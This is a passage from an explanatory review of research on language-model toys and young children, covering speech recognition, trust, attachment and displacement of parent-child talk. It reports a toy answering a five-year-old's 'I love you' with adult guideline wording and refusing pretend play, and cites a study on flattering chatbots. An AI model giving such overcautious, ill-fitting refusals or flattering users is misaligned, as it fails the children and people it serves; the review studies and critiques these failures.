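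Microphone placement may explain part of the difference. In the first set, teachers and children wore microphones close to their mouths, whereas a toy may be lying face down on the far side of the rug with the television on. Background noise has a large effect. The winning competition entry had an error rate of about 19% overall and 48% on noisy classroom recordings. Flasterstein and colleagues also cite a test in which commercial products had error rates from 11% to over 60% on difficult recordings of conversation between adults.

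Speech systems are barely usable for toddlers. The 2025 review describes one that was used to identify individual speech sounds, not whole words, in home recordings of two toddlers. It got 60% of the sounds wrong.

A misheard word does little harm in a reading exercise, where the software can check it against the expected text, but open conversation has no expected text. The ELLA robot said goodbye and shut down when a child had asked for another story, and it implied that correct answers were wrong. One four-year-old who didn't get the extra story he had asked for told the researchers that the robot "doesn't want to talk to me", though the logs showed a recognition error. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) notes that children often blame themselves when a voice agent fails to understand them, and that they speak louder, repeat themselves or slow down. Families also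 adapted to ELLA, which couldn't tell speakers apart, by moving it to a bedroom or hushing siblings.

Telling speakers apart is a separate technical problem. Systems trained on adult voices make many more errors on age groups missing from their training data, according to *Exploring Speech Foundation Models for Speaker Diarization Across Lifespan* (2026). If the boy's mother says "Careful!" halfway through his sentence, the rabbit's language model may receive "he wants careful that one".

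### Does the model talk like a parent?

Even if the speech system transcribes every word correctly, the model still has to reply in a way that a three-year-old can follow and learn from. Researchers can compare its replies with those of caregivers in CHILDES, a large archive of transcribed conversations with children.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024) had two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, play the caregiver. GPT-4o was closer to real caregivers on sentence features such as length, and Llama 3 was closer on word choice. Both models' replies were closer in meaning to what the child had just said than real caregivers' replies were, and they varied less in content.

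If a child says "bus go", such a model might reply, "Yes, the bus is going! Go, bus, go!" A mother might say, "It's going to Nana's. Where are your shoes?" The model's reply fits the child's remark better, but the mother's adds more new content. The home recordings of infants suggested that echoing a child doesn't always help, so closer alignment isn't necessarily better.

*Age-Dependent Analysis and Stochastic Generation of Child-Directed Speech* (2024) instead trained a model on child-directed speech. The model's sentences matched the originals almost exactly in length and mix of parts of speech, but they used a smaller vocabulary and were easier to predict. Both studies found that machines can imitate the form of child-directed speech more easily than its variety. The models are two years old, and newer ones may do better. Both studies worked from transcripts, which leave out pitch and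 pace, and neither tested whether any child learned from the output.

Designers can shape a model's speech with instructions. ELLA's makers told it to write 200-word stories in short, simple sentences and to build each story around one word chosen by a parent, such as "clumsy" or "perseverance". The word appeared about seven times per story. Open-ended chat doesn't guarantee that much repetition.

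Ten children aged 4 to 6, six of them under six, had the robot at home for eight days. On a picture test, they recognised on average 2.6 more of their four words at the end than at the start. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group. Parents had picked the words, were present at most sessions and sometimes practised the words at other times, so they might have achieved as much without the robot.

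### Which one is "that one"?

When a young boy points at a toy bus and says "that one," his words don't identify the bus without the gesture. A parent beside him can see where he is pointing and hand him the bus. A toy with only a microphone picks up just the words, so the best it can do is ask, "Which one do you mean?", and he may well answer by pointing again, which the toy can't detect.

In one ELLA session, after a story about a pink axolotl (a kind of salamander), a four-year-old asked the robot to wait and ran off to fetch her own toy axolotl. The robot kept asking questions while she was out of the room. When she came back and held up the toy, it defined "gumption", the word the story was meant to teach. ELLA's camera recorded video for the researchers, but its language model worked from a transcript of the child's speech, so the toy was not part of the model's input.

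A camera therefore helps only if the model receives the pictures. Many current models accept images along with speech, and one of these could probably have recognised the axolotl and said something about it. Working out what a child is pointing at is harder. The camera has to face the right way, which it often won't if the child is holding the toy by one ear. The software then has to match "that one" to the moment he pointed and follow the line of his finger to one object among twenty on the floor.

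Even if the toy rabbit identifies the bus, joint attention also requires the boy to know that the rabbit has seen it, and its sewn-on eyes can't show him that. The rabbit could say "the red bus!", which would at least tell him that his message got through.

### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

University of Cambridge researchers saw all these failures together when they watched preschoolers play with a language-model toy. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson released their report, *AI in the Early Years*, on 13 March 2026, according to *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), a notice from CHIA, the Cambridge AI centre that Gibson co-directs.

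Spichak reports that the researchers' literature review found only seven earlier studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before language models spread through the toy market. Luka, the reading penguin, was the only toy in those studies that is on sale.

University of Cambridge researchers surveyed people who work in early education, then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. According to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, 69% of the practitioners surveyed said the sector needed more guidance, and nearly half didn't know where to find reliable information on AI safety. The preprint *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that early years workers thought AI toys might have a role in language and communication, but not as friends, and worried that any benefits would go only to families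 who could afford them.

The researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio Interactive, at London children's centres. Sim reports in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns* that the children were 3 to 5 years old and the toy contained an OpenAI chatbot. The project focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage. After filming, the researchers interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the children talk.

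Gabbo was bad at pretending. In two exchanges, it gave accurate replies that stopped the game. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. When a child said it was time to go to sleep, Gabbo replied that it did not sleep.

It also worked less well when more than one person was playing. It sometimes took a parent's voice for the child's, talked over children, and didn't respond when they tried to interrupt. Several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to be listening.

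The emotional exchanges got the most press coverage. When one three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard it as "you're sad", according to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*. The toy told him not to worry, because it was "a happy little bot", and suggested that they keep the fun going. The recogniser got one of the two words wrong, and the reply would have been reasonable if the child had said "you're sad". The researchers worry that he may have concluded that his sadness didn't matter.

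In the other well-known exchange, a five-year-old said, "I love you," and Gabbo answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The toy seems to have heard the child correctly, but a safety rule produced wording meant for adults. Gibson told Dezeen that this might be overcompensation. She doesn't think a toy should tell a child it loves them back, but suggests it could call the remark sweet, explain that it is just a toy without feelings like the child's, and invite a hug. She added that families would need to try this out first.

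Most of the parents and educators in the study thought the toys could help children develop communication skills, and some practitioners expected that they might eventually support language. CHIA's notice presents this as a finding. It is better to treat it as an opinion, because the University of Cambridge's longer account attributes it to practitioners, and nobody measured the children's language.

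The study observed 14 children with one toy, so it can show that these failures happen but not how often. The published examples are probably among the most striking. The children were meeting Gabbo for the first time, in a children's centre with researchers filming. After a week at home, they might have adapted to it or stopped using it. The study didn't compare Gabbo with another toy, a person or a different language model, and companies can change the software in a toy like this at any time. A few filmed play sessions also can't measure how such toys influence development, although the university describes the study as the first systematic one of how they may do so.

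Small studies suggest that these breakdowns also happen with older children. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave Gabbo and two other Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11. Conversation broke down often, and the children responded by testing and provoking the toys. Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) point out in *If My Toy Could Talk* that research on how children actually use such toys is still limited.

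### What better engineering can fix

The guidelines message should be the easiest failure to fix, since it takes only a better-written rule and some testing with children. The refusal to pretend is nearly as easy to fix in simple cases, because language models make up stories readily and a maker can instruct one to accept imaginary presents with delight. It is harder to tell when a child is pretending. "Teddy's fallen in the water" could be part of a game or describe a real accident in the bathroom, and a toy with only a microphone has little information to tell which.

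Delays will shrink too. After the first design workshops, ELLA's makers changed the robot to detect the end of a child's turn faster and to start speaking before the software had converted its whole reply to audio. The robot that responded faster to adults still took about 1.5 seconds to generate each reply and convert it to audio, but faster models should reduce that time.

Speech recognition for four- and five-year-olds in a quiet room will probably soon be good enough for simple conversation. The best competition entries took only a day or two to train, with an estimated $50 to $250 of computing. Recordings are scarcer than computing power. The competition's collection of about 515 hours was large for children's speech but small by the standards of the field. Toddlers' speech is much harder to recognize because there are fewer recordings and the sounds are often ambiguous. A father may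 know that "guh" means the blue cup because he has heard it at every breakfast for a month.

That kind of knowledge is hard to build into a toy. A toy's memory is mostly what people said within range of its microphone. ToyTalk, the system that Xiao and colleagues built for children aged 7 to 9, gives its language model the 12 most recent messages and a summary of anything earlier. A product could store far more, including video if it had a camera, but to match a parent's knowledge of the child's history, it would have to be switched on for most of his day. Few families would accept that much recording, for good reason.

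Software is also limited by not having a capable body. One child in the Cambridge study suggested that she and Gabbo play hide-and-seek. A plush toy can count to ten, but it can't hide or look for her. It also can't pass a toy bus to a boy, or notice that he has gone quiet because he is about to cry. Robots may eventually do some of these things, but the AI toys that families can buy now mostly can't.

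### When the toy works well

A clumsy toy and a fluent one call for different precautions. A clumsy toy may frustrate a child, ignore something important he says or teach him to shout, but its influence is limited because children tend to give up on a partner that keeps misunderstanding them. A toy that waits for him to finish his sentence, plays along with a pretend gift and remembers his grandmother's name will be more fun to play with and probably better at teaching him words. He will also have more reason to keep talking to it and to tell it things he might otherwise have told an adult.

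A fluent reply can also hide an error. Children aged 7 to 9 who used ToyTalk typically corrected a character when it got something wrong and then tested it again. A three-year-old is less likely to work out what has happened, so he depends more on an adult noticing. A parent in the kitchen can hear a child arguing with a toy that keeps interrupting him, but she is much less likely to notice a problem when the toy gives a warm reply to a sentence he never said.

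## Trust, attachment and what children think a talking machine is

How much harm a fluent but wrong answer can do depends partly on what the child thinks is talking to her. A preschooler who thinks a talking plush rabbit is a clever gadget may dismiss a wrong answer more easily than one who thinks it is a friend. Psychologists have studied this by asking children what machines are and testing whom they believe when a person and a machine disagree. Most studies used robots on video or voice assistants without a language model. Almost none include children under three, who are too young for the interviews.

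### Hearts, gears and being alive

In *Between living and nonliving*, Kim, Yi and Lee (2019) showed four videos of a woman with a humanoid robot to 120 Korean children, 40 each at ages 3, 4 and 5. In one video, the robot stood still and made meaningless sounds. In another, it stood still but answered her with fitting words and facial expressions. In the other two, it moved, at random in one and while answering her in the other. After each video, the researchers asked whether the robot was alive, whether it ate, grew and breathed, whether it could think or feel happy, and whether it was born or made by people.

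Three-year-olds tended to call the robot alive whatever it did. Five-year-olds did so more often when its replies were contingent, but movement alone made no significant difference to their answers. More than 70% of five-year-olds called the robot alive when it moved and answered, but few of these children thought it ate, grew or breathed. The five-year-olds seem to have judged life mainly by signs of a mind. The odds that they called the robot alive rose about fourfold for each of the two mental abilities they credited it with. Giving fitting replies, a language model's main skill, is therefore the feature most likely to make a five-year-old call a machine alive.

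The 70% may be too high. The most lifelike robot always came last, after the children had answered the same questions three times, and some may have thought the adult wanted a new answer. The researchers also left out children who had already used such robots.

In *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots*, Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois (2023) asked 44 three-year-olds and 45 five-year-olds whether body parts, such as a heart, or machine parts, such as gears, belonged inside an animal, an artifact and two robots. This task doesn't depend on the word "alive". Both age groups answered correctly for the animal and the artifact. For the robots, three-year-olds chose body parts and machine parts about equally often, while five-year-olds chose machine parts.

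The researchers also interviewed the same children about whether each thing was alive and could think or feel. Three-year-olds did no better than chance, even for the animals. Interviews therefore seem to underrate what three-year-olds know. The three-year-olds in the Korean study may have called every robot alive partly because they found the questions hard. Five-year-olds answered correctly about a small wheeled robot but did no better than chance on the humanoid one, even though they knew it had machine parts inside.

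### Between a thing and a person

A dog eats, moves, feels and responds, while a spoon does none of these. A smart speaker answers questions and may remember a name, but it doesn't eat or move, so a child who relies on these clues gets mixed evidence.

Xu and Warschauer (2020) asked children aged 3 to 6 to describe a Google Assistant they had talked to. Most called it a device, a machine or a phone, and 17% called it a human or a girl. Others described it as something like a person but not one. Only three-year-olds took it for a living being, and all the six-year-olds called it an object. Most children thought it could think and remember, but fewer thought it had feelings. They often gave its ability to hold a conversation as their reason.

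A child can know that a toy isn't alive and still believe it chose to play with her. For *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) told 37 children aged 6 to 10 about an AI called SmartBot. Although 95% said it was not alive, their views varied on whether it could make decisions or have feelings.

A machine's moral standing concerns how people should treat it. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) found that children aged 4 to 11 generally thought it wrong to hit or yell at a voice assistant or a robot. Their reasons may be more practical than sympathetic. When Oh and colleagues (2025) asked children aged about 8 to 10 why they shouldn't mistreat an Alexa device, the children mostly talked about breaking something useful and expensive. Preschoolers may have other reasons, so researchers need to ask them too.

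### Whom children ask and whom they believe

To measure trust, psychologists give children two sources of information and see which they choose. In the classic method, described in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, a child watches two informants name familiar objects. One is always right, and the other makes mistakes, such as calling a cup a shoe. The researcher then shows the child an object the child can't name. The child either chooses which informant to ask or hears a different name from each and chooses which to believe. Preschoolers mostly choose the informant who was right before.

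Stower, Kappas and Sommer used this method with 111 children aged 3 to 6, who watched videos of a person and a robot. The children preferred whichever had been accurate, and leaned towards the robot when both had been accurate. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that the younger children preferred the robot more strongly and that older ones increasingly preferred the person. Children also tended to choose the robot as a friend and to say they would tell it a secret. Novelty could explain much of this, since the children saw the robot only briefly, but the choice about secrets matters for real products. Zero to Three's *Preschoolers and AI* warns that preschoolers may not understand that an AI tool can record what they say.

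Other experiments suggest that the youngest children are more forgiving of mistakes by people than by robots. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, had 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 watch either a robot or an adult, so that no child had to choose between them. Children trusted an accurate robot as much as an accurate adult, but the younger children were more willing to accept a new word from an inaccurate adult than from an inaccurate robot.

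In *Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human* (2023), five-year-olds chose an accurate robot over an inaccurate person, while three-year-olds had no preference. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found a similar age difference when the informants used gestures instead of words. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with the robot.

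These results are compatible. A three-year-old may find a robot appealing when nobody has made a mistake, and still give a person the benefit of the doubt after a mistake. By age five, children give more weight to accuracy than to who is speaking.

Children's trust also depends on what they want to know. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) found that children aged 4 to 5 and 7 to 8 tended to trust a voice assistant for facts, such as what an animal eats, and a person for personal information. The older children drew this distinction more sharply.

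### When the rival is a teacher

*How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested trust in scientific explanations with 310 children aged 4 to 6. In one experiment, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and another child, and in a second, 167 chose between an assistant and a teacher. For each of five science questions, the children first said whom they would ask, then heard an answer from each source and said whose answer they liked. One source always gave a real explanation, such as that rain falls because clouds fill with water and get too heavy, while the other gave a circular one, such as that it rains because water falls from the sky.

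Most children preferred to ask the assistant and to believe it, even when the alternative was a teacher. The paper reports significance levels for these preferences but not percentages. Majorities of roughly 61% to 64% would have reached those levels, so the preference may have been fairly modest.

Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations. This fits their first experiment better than their second, in which the alternative to the assistant was a teacher. There, children were more likely to side with the assistant when it had given the real explanations. When the teacher had given them, children were evenly split over which was better at answering science questions. They also say that six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did, but their estimates of that difference are too imprecise to support the claim.

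The comparison also favoured the assistant because children could pick the device they knew most about, while the teacher and the other child were strangers in pictures. An experimenter read out all the answers over a video call, so the children weren't responding to an assistant's voice or speed. The experiments are better evidence of Alexa and Siri's reputation among preschoolers than of how children react when they talk to an assistant.

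### Mistakes a child can catch

Children correct for a machine's errors when they notice them. Brink and Wellman found that three-year-olds preferred to learn from an accurate robot rather than an inaccurate one. According to The Psychologist, this preference was stronger among children who thought the robots could think and make decisions. It disappeared when the machines lacked human-like features. Three-year-olds may therefore scrutinize a toy with a face more than a speaker without one.

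Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, had children aged 3 to 9 play a game in which a person or a robot guessed which box hid a doll. Children stopped following a partner who kept guessing wrong. They trusted the partner again after enough correct guesses, but regaining their trust took longer than first winning it. Overall, they treated the robot and the person much the same. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, 168 children aged 4 to 7 played another guessing game with a person or a robot that began to give wrong answers. The older children were less trusting than the younger children and adults, and became even more sceptical after errors.

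In all these experiments, the child could see that the partner was wrong. An AI toy is more likely to mislead a child about something she doesn't know, such as what a jellyfish eats, and it will usually sound as sure as when it is right. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* tested the effect of confidence with human speakers. Preschoolers sided with a confident speaker over a hesitant one on 58.8% of trials when they had nothing else to go on. After they had heard the confident speaker make mistakes and the hesitant one get things right, the figure fell to about 40%. A record of mistakes can therefore outweigh a confident tone, but a child alone with a toy may never find out that it has made any.

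### Telling a child "I am a computer"

Some laws now require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. The disclosure protects a preschooler only if she understands it and it changes what she does, for instance by making her doubt an answer or take a worry to her father instead.

A child can understand a fact about a machine without drawing the conclusion an adult would. Most of the Korean three-year-olds who called a robot alive said that people had made it, but they still tended to say it eats, grows or breathes. A child may learn even less from hearing "I am a computer" if she thinks computers have feelings.

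Goldman and colleagues describe an experiment on sharing that comes closest to a direct test with preschoolers. Children aged 4 to 9 watched videos of two robots answering the question "What makes you happy?" One answered as if it had feelings, and the other said it didn't know because it couldn't feel happy or sad. Children shared more with the robot that seemed to have feelings, whether it looked human or was built from Lego. How a machine describes itself can therefore affect how children treat it. But the robot that denied having feelings also gave a less friendly answer, and children who share less with a robot don't necessarily believe it less or tell it fewer secrets.

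In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed 95 older children, aged 6 to 9, pictures of four robots that differed only in colour, and told them explicitly what each robot could do. The children then rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

| Description of the robot | Want to be friends | Want to learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot do anything the child can do | 1.19 | 1.27 |
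| Can think, remember, choose and talk | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Can feel happiness, sadness and love | 2.38 | 2.07 |
| Can feel hunger, pain and tiredness | 2.17 | 1.86 |

Hearing that a robot had no human abilities roughly halved the children's wish to be its friend. A chatbot telling children that it is a computer would probably reduce that wish less. A toy that says it is only a computer, then tells a joke and remembers the child's birthday, behaves like the robot in the second row. The researchers hadn't said whether that robot had feelings, and the children wanted to be its friend about as much as they did with the robot that could love.

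Children may not see a humanoid robot as more like a technology than a person, even if adults repeatedly tell them it is. Van Straten and colleagues drew this conclusion from the ambiguous results of an experiment with 144 children aged 8 and 9, which *Anthropomorphizing Technology* describes. There is little reason to expect such reminders to work better with four-year-olds.

Telling children that they are talking to a machine is still worthwhile, because it is honest and takes almost no effort. But none of these experiments tested whether preschoolers who are told this become more careful about what they believe or confide.

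### A playmate that never minds

The best-known worry about AI companions is that they are too easy to get along with. In *Are AI Toys Safe for Children?*, Suskind, a paediatric surgeon who studies early brain development, argues that children become resilient through small frustrations. For example, a parent misunderstands a request or a sibling takes a favourite toy, and the child and the other person then make up. Suskind thinks that children used to an agreeable toy may come to expect, and even prefer, more patience than any person has.

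Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) make the same argument in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*. When a friend gets tired of a game or bursts into tears, a child has to work out what to do. A machine can disagree with her, but it has no needs of its own and never has to be comforted. Hirsh-Pasek warns more broadly that simulated interaction could put contingent exchanges between people at risk.

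Suskind acknowledges that nobody has run randomised trials. Her argument relies on research about human relationships, including work on children whose early relationships were inconsistent. Like the orphanage studies, this research doesn't show how much everyday frustration children need. Research on conversational turns, such as the brain scans by Romeo and colleagues, doesn't show this either, because it measured how much people talked with children, not how they resolved quarrels.

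Suskind also says that developing brains don't distinguish artificial from human input as long as it is responsive. That claim is too broad, since toddlers in the Canadian word-learning study learned from a person's gaze but not from a responsive robot's.

A study in *Science* provides better evidence that agreeable machines can affect human relationships. Sparks (2026), in *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That’s Bad for Students*, reports that flattering chatbots can make people more convinced they are right and less willing to repair a relationship after a disagreement. The study didn't test young children, but it does show that the effect Suskind fears is possible.

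Today's machines also often frustrate children, but this doesn't seem to give them much practice at repairing misunderstandings. Li, Thomas, Yu and Xu (2024) had children aged 4 to 8 make up stories with either a person or an agent that used a language model. Misunderstandings were more common with the agent, but children were less likely to try to repair them and often went along with what it said. Gampe and colleagues (2023) staged misunderstandings with 5- and 6-year-olds, who were less likely to keep talking afterwards if their partner was a voice assistant.

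### Teddy bears, imaginary friends and manners

One objection to Suskind is that teddy bears are perfectly compliant too, and nobody thinks they harm children's relationships with people. Suskind accepts that children have always talked to toys, but argues that a child with an ordinary bear has to invent both sides of the conversation, which takes more thought than talking to a toy that replies. This is plausible, though she cites no experiment that compares the two kinds of play.

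Imaginary friends support the reply less well, because they aren't always compliant. The psychologist Marjorie Taylor has described children whose imaginary friends argue with them or refuse to do as they are told. The child has to imagine what the friend wants, which may be practice in thinking about another person's wishes. The comparison with older toys therefore shows that a compliant companion needn't be harmful, but not what happens when a machine, rather than the child, makes up the companion's side of the conversation.

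Children may also keep their manners for machines separate from their manners for people. In an experiment by Aeschlimann and colleagues (2020), children were more likely to offer help and information to a person than to a voice assistant. But habits learned with a machine can carry over to people. Hiniker, Wang and Tran (2021) taught children aged 5 to 10 to say "Bungo" when they wanted a slow-talking agent to speed up. When the children's parents then secretly slowed their own speech, at least half the children said "Bungo" to them, and 55% of parents reported that this continued at home. A silly word is fun to repeat, so the experiment doesn't show that children who order a voice assistant about will start to treat people the same way, and the evidence for that is mostly anecdotal.

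A machine can encourage children to play together. Pantoja and colleagues (2019) gave 3- and 4-year-olds toy animals that could speak. When researchers secretly typed the animals' speech, they could bring children who were drifting apart back to a shared game. When the children controlled the speech from a tablet, they made the animals talk almost twice a minute and spent less time playing with each other.

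The worry about compliant partners is therefore reasonable but untested, and its strength depends on how much time a child spends with the machine and with other children. Half an hour a day with the machine is unlikely to matter much to a child with siblings or a nursery place, because other children will disagree with her as often as she needs. A child who rarely meets other children has more to lose if a toy becomes her main playmate.

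### Fondness and attachment

Suskind also fears that AI toys will direct children away from healthy attachment. Psychologists who follow John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth use "attachment" to mean a child's bond with a particular caregiver, which is narrower than the everyday sense in which a child can be attached to a toy. A toddler goes to that caregiver when she is hurt or frightened, protests when they leave, and explores more confidently when they are near. The bond develops over months of care and is usually visible before the first birthday. Researchers assess it by briefly separating a toddler from her parent in an unfamiliar room and watching what she does when the parent returns.

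Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe two children, aged 5 and 6, who named an AI toy "Gremmy", tied a bow round its ear and tucked it into a doll's bed. In the Cambridge study, a five-year-old told a toy "I love you". Such behaviour shows fondness, but it doesn't show that a child would go to the toy for comfort after a fall. The line between fondness and attachment isn't perfectly sharp, since a familiar blanket can calm many toddlers in a strange place, though few parents would see it as a replacement for themselves.

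A child's fondness for a toy can still affect what the child does. When Gremmy's battery ran out, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house without asking an adult. Some of the philosophers discussed in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* also worry that a robot that acts like a friend may deceive the child about what it is, an ethical objection that doesn't depend on developmental harm.

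Research on attachment to AI has barely started. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy and research documents on children and AI from 2020 to 2025. Only 5.26% explored relationship formation and attachment, which would be two documents if the total was 38.

To show that a toy had weakened attachment, researchers would need evidence that distressed children had begun to seek the toy instead of their caregivers, or that caregivers had begun to respond less. The second seems more likely. A toddler probably won't stop wanting her father because a toy rabbit speaks kindly to her, but he may comfort her less often if handing her the rabbit usually stops the crying.

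## What happens to talk between children and adults

A talking toy may also lead parents to talk to their children less. Researchers call this displacement, meaning that a device replaces time or talk a child would otherwise have had with people. It matters because children who have more conversational turns with adults tend to have better language later. Nobody seems to have measured displacement by AI toys yet. The nearest evidence comes from studies of screens, electronic toys that play recorded speech, and parents' phones.

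### What the half hour replaces

How much conversation with adults a child loses during half an hour with a talking toy depends on what the toy replaces. Suppose a three-year-old usually has 50 conversational turns with her parents over dinner, but only five during half an hour of television. If she spends the time alone with a talking toy rabbit instead, she might have five turns with adults. She would then lose 45 turns if the rabbit replaced dinner and none if it replaced television. If it replaced dinner once and television four times, she would lose an average of nine turns per session.

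Time with conversational AI may also affect how parents and children talk during the rest of the day. A mother who gets half an hour to cook or rest while her child talks to the AI may have more patience for a bedtime story, or the child may start asking for the AI at bedtime. *Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children's Picture Exploration* (2026) tested software that reacts to where a child looks in a picture book. Parents hoped it would lighten their load but worried that it would leave less time for reading together.

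In interviews for *A Process Framework of Family AI Use in Early Education and Care*, Chinese parents said that AI added to human interaction rather than displacing it. They may be right about their own homes, but parents are poorly placed to judge, because few people would notice nine missing conversational turns in a day of several hundred.

### Sixteen-hour recordings in 220 homes

The best recent evidence on screens is *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (Brushe, Haag and colleagues, 2024), which followed 220 Australian families with children aged 12 to 36 months. Every six months, the child wore a small recorder in a vest pocket for 16 hours on an ordinary day at home. Software counted adult words, the child's vocalisations and conversational turns. It also flagged electronic noise, and researchers listened to those stretches to tell screens from microwaves and other appliances. The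 Telethon Kids Institute notes that the screen-time total included screens a parent was using near the child.

Average screen time rose from 88 minutes a day at 12 months to 172 at 36 months. The researchers adjusted for the child's age and sex, the mother's education, the main caregiver's psychological distress, the number of other children at home and how often the family did things like singing together. They found no clear link between screen time and talk at 12 months. From 18 months, more screen time generally went with less talk, although the result for adult words at 24 months could be due to chance. The estimated reductions in talk were largest at 36 months. Multiplying them by the average screen time at that age gives the figures most news reports quoted.

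| At 36 months | Fewer per minute of screen time | Fewer per day, at 172 minutes | Actual daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult words | 6.62 | 1,139 | 16,303 |
| Child's vocalisations | 4.9 | 843 | 3,307 |
| Conversational turns | 1.13 | 194 | 734 |

The figure of 1.13 fewer turns per minute of screen time looks too large to be purely the effect of screens. Adding the 194 missing turns to the 734 that children actually had makes 928, or about 1.19 turns per waking minute if a child slept for three of the 16 hours. A loss of 1.13 turns per minute would therefore mean that conversation almost stopped whenever a screen was on, and few families talk that little while watching television.

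The adjustment for age may have inflated the estimate. Conversational turns rose from 369 a day at 12 months to 709 at 24 months and then levelled off. The statistical model appears to use a steady rise instead, so it would predict too many turns at 36 months, and part of the shortfall could be wrongly attributed to screens. Before any adjustment, screen time had no significant link with turns at 36 months.

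Other explanations would remain possible even if the statistical model were perfect. A parent with flu may talk less and put on more cartoons. Some parents may give a quiet child more screen time because she rarely starts a conversation. A loud television can also keep the recorder from picking up speech.

Brushe and colleagues cite a 2009 study of 329 children aged 2 to 48 months that deals with some of these problems. It compared days when a child heard a lot of television with days when the same child heard little. On high-television days, children vocalised less and took fewer conversational turns, and adults spoke 770 fewer words for each additional hour of television. Comparing each child with herself removes lasting differences between families, but not differences between days, such as a parent being ill. Screens probably displace some talk, but the true loss at age 3 is likely to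 be well below 194 turns a day.

### Parents who let the toy do the talking

A noisy toy may reduce talk even when a parent sits down to play. Sosa (2016), in *Association of the type of toy used during play*, recorded 26 parents with children aged 10 to 16 months in 15-minute sessions at home. According to Science News' *Noisy toys mute conversations*, the electronic toys included a baby laptop, a toy phone and a talking farm, and the traditional toys included a wooden puzzle, a shape-sorter and rubber blocks. The families also had five board books.

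Parents spoke about 40 words a minute with the electronic toys, 56 with the traditional toys and 67 with the books. At those rates, parents would say roughly 480 fewer words in half an hour with electronic toys than with traditional toys, and 820 fewer than with books. With the electronic toys, parents also responded to their children less often, and parents and children took fewer conversational turns.

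What parents said changed as well. Sosa counted words from three categories of content, and these made up about 5% of parents' words with electronic toys, 7% with traditional toys and 10% with books. So the electronic toys seem to have reduced these more informative words even more than they reduced talk overall. Sosa thinks parents talk less when something else is already talking.

Sosa's study used a small sample of volunteers and short sessions, though most other experiments with electronic toys have had similar results. The toys in her study played recorded sounds and phrases, whereas a language-model toy can pause or prompt a parent to join in. It could equally reduce parents' talk further, because a toy that answers everything leaves them fewer chances to speak. Sosa's findings are a good reason to test AI toys with a parent present, but we can't use them to predict the results.

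### A phone call in the middle of a lesson

Parents can also turn away because of their own devices. In an experiment described in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Reed, 2015), 38 parents each taught their two-year-old two invented verbs, with 60 seconds to teach each one. During one lesson, an experimenter phoned the parent after 30 seconds and chatted for half a minute about morning coffee. The parent then taught for the remaining 30 seconds.

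The researchers then gave the children the same kind of looking test as in the video-call verb experiment. The children looked at the correct action 64% of the time when the lesson had been uninterrupted and 51% of the time when a phone call had interrupted it, a statistically significant difference. Looking at it 50% of the time would mean no preference. Parents had said the interrupted verb at least as often as the other one (about 23 times compared with 20), so hearing it less often doesn't explain the difference.

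Reed then tried to find out why the call did harm, with less clear results. In one follow-up, experimenters paused to answer text messages while teaching words for actions to 38 two-year-olds. Children learned when the pause came after the word and its action, but not when it came between them or before them. Separating the word from the action can't explain why children failed to learn when the pause came before both.

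In another follow-up, the experimenter took a phone call during some lessons. In others, a disco ball suddenly lit up, giving adult and child something new to look at together. A third group had no interruption. Only the children who saw the disco ball learned the verbs. Reed suggests that a shared distraction does less damage than one that takes the adult away. But the children with no interruption didn't learn the verbs either, so the experiment doesn't show that the phone call prevented learning.

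The original experiment is still decent evidence that a parent's brief withdrawal can disrupt a short lesson, but it doesn't show how often phones do this in ordinary life. A University of Texas study comes closer to measuring that by matching audio from recorders worn by infants with logs from their mothers' phones. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that infants heard 16% less speech when their mothers were using the phone. This is a correlation, and mothers may pick up the phone when the baby is already content or dozing. With AI toys, the equivalent risk is that parents have more time to look at their phones while their child chats happily to a toy rabbit.

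### E-books that make parents talk more

Technology can also increase family talk if its makers design it to do so. The clearest example is an e-book from the team that ran the "modi" experiment. *An Enhanced eBook Facilitates Parent-Child Talk During Shared Reading* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2020) describes a narrated story with an added cartoon character. After the narrator read a page, the character might ask who was the tallest in the family, or suggest talking about what it's like to ride on someone's shoulders. The idea comes from dialogic reading, which parents normally learn in training sessions that take time and travel money.

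Lower-income parents who read the e-book with the character to their 3- to 5-year-olds talked more than three times as much as parents who read the same e-book without it. Their children also talked much more and used more varied words. By the end of the session, the parents were asking questions of their own. The character used no AI and couldn't hear anyone. It worked by giving parents questions to ask, so the children got replies from someone who knew them.

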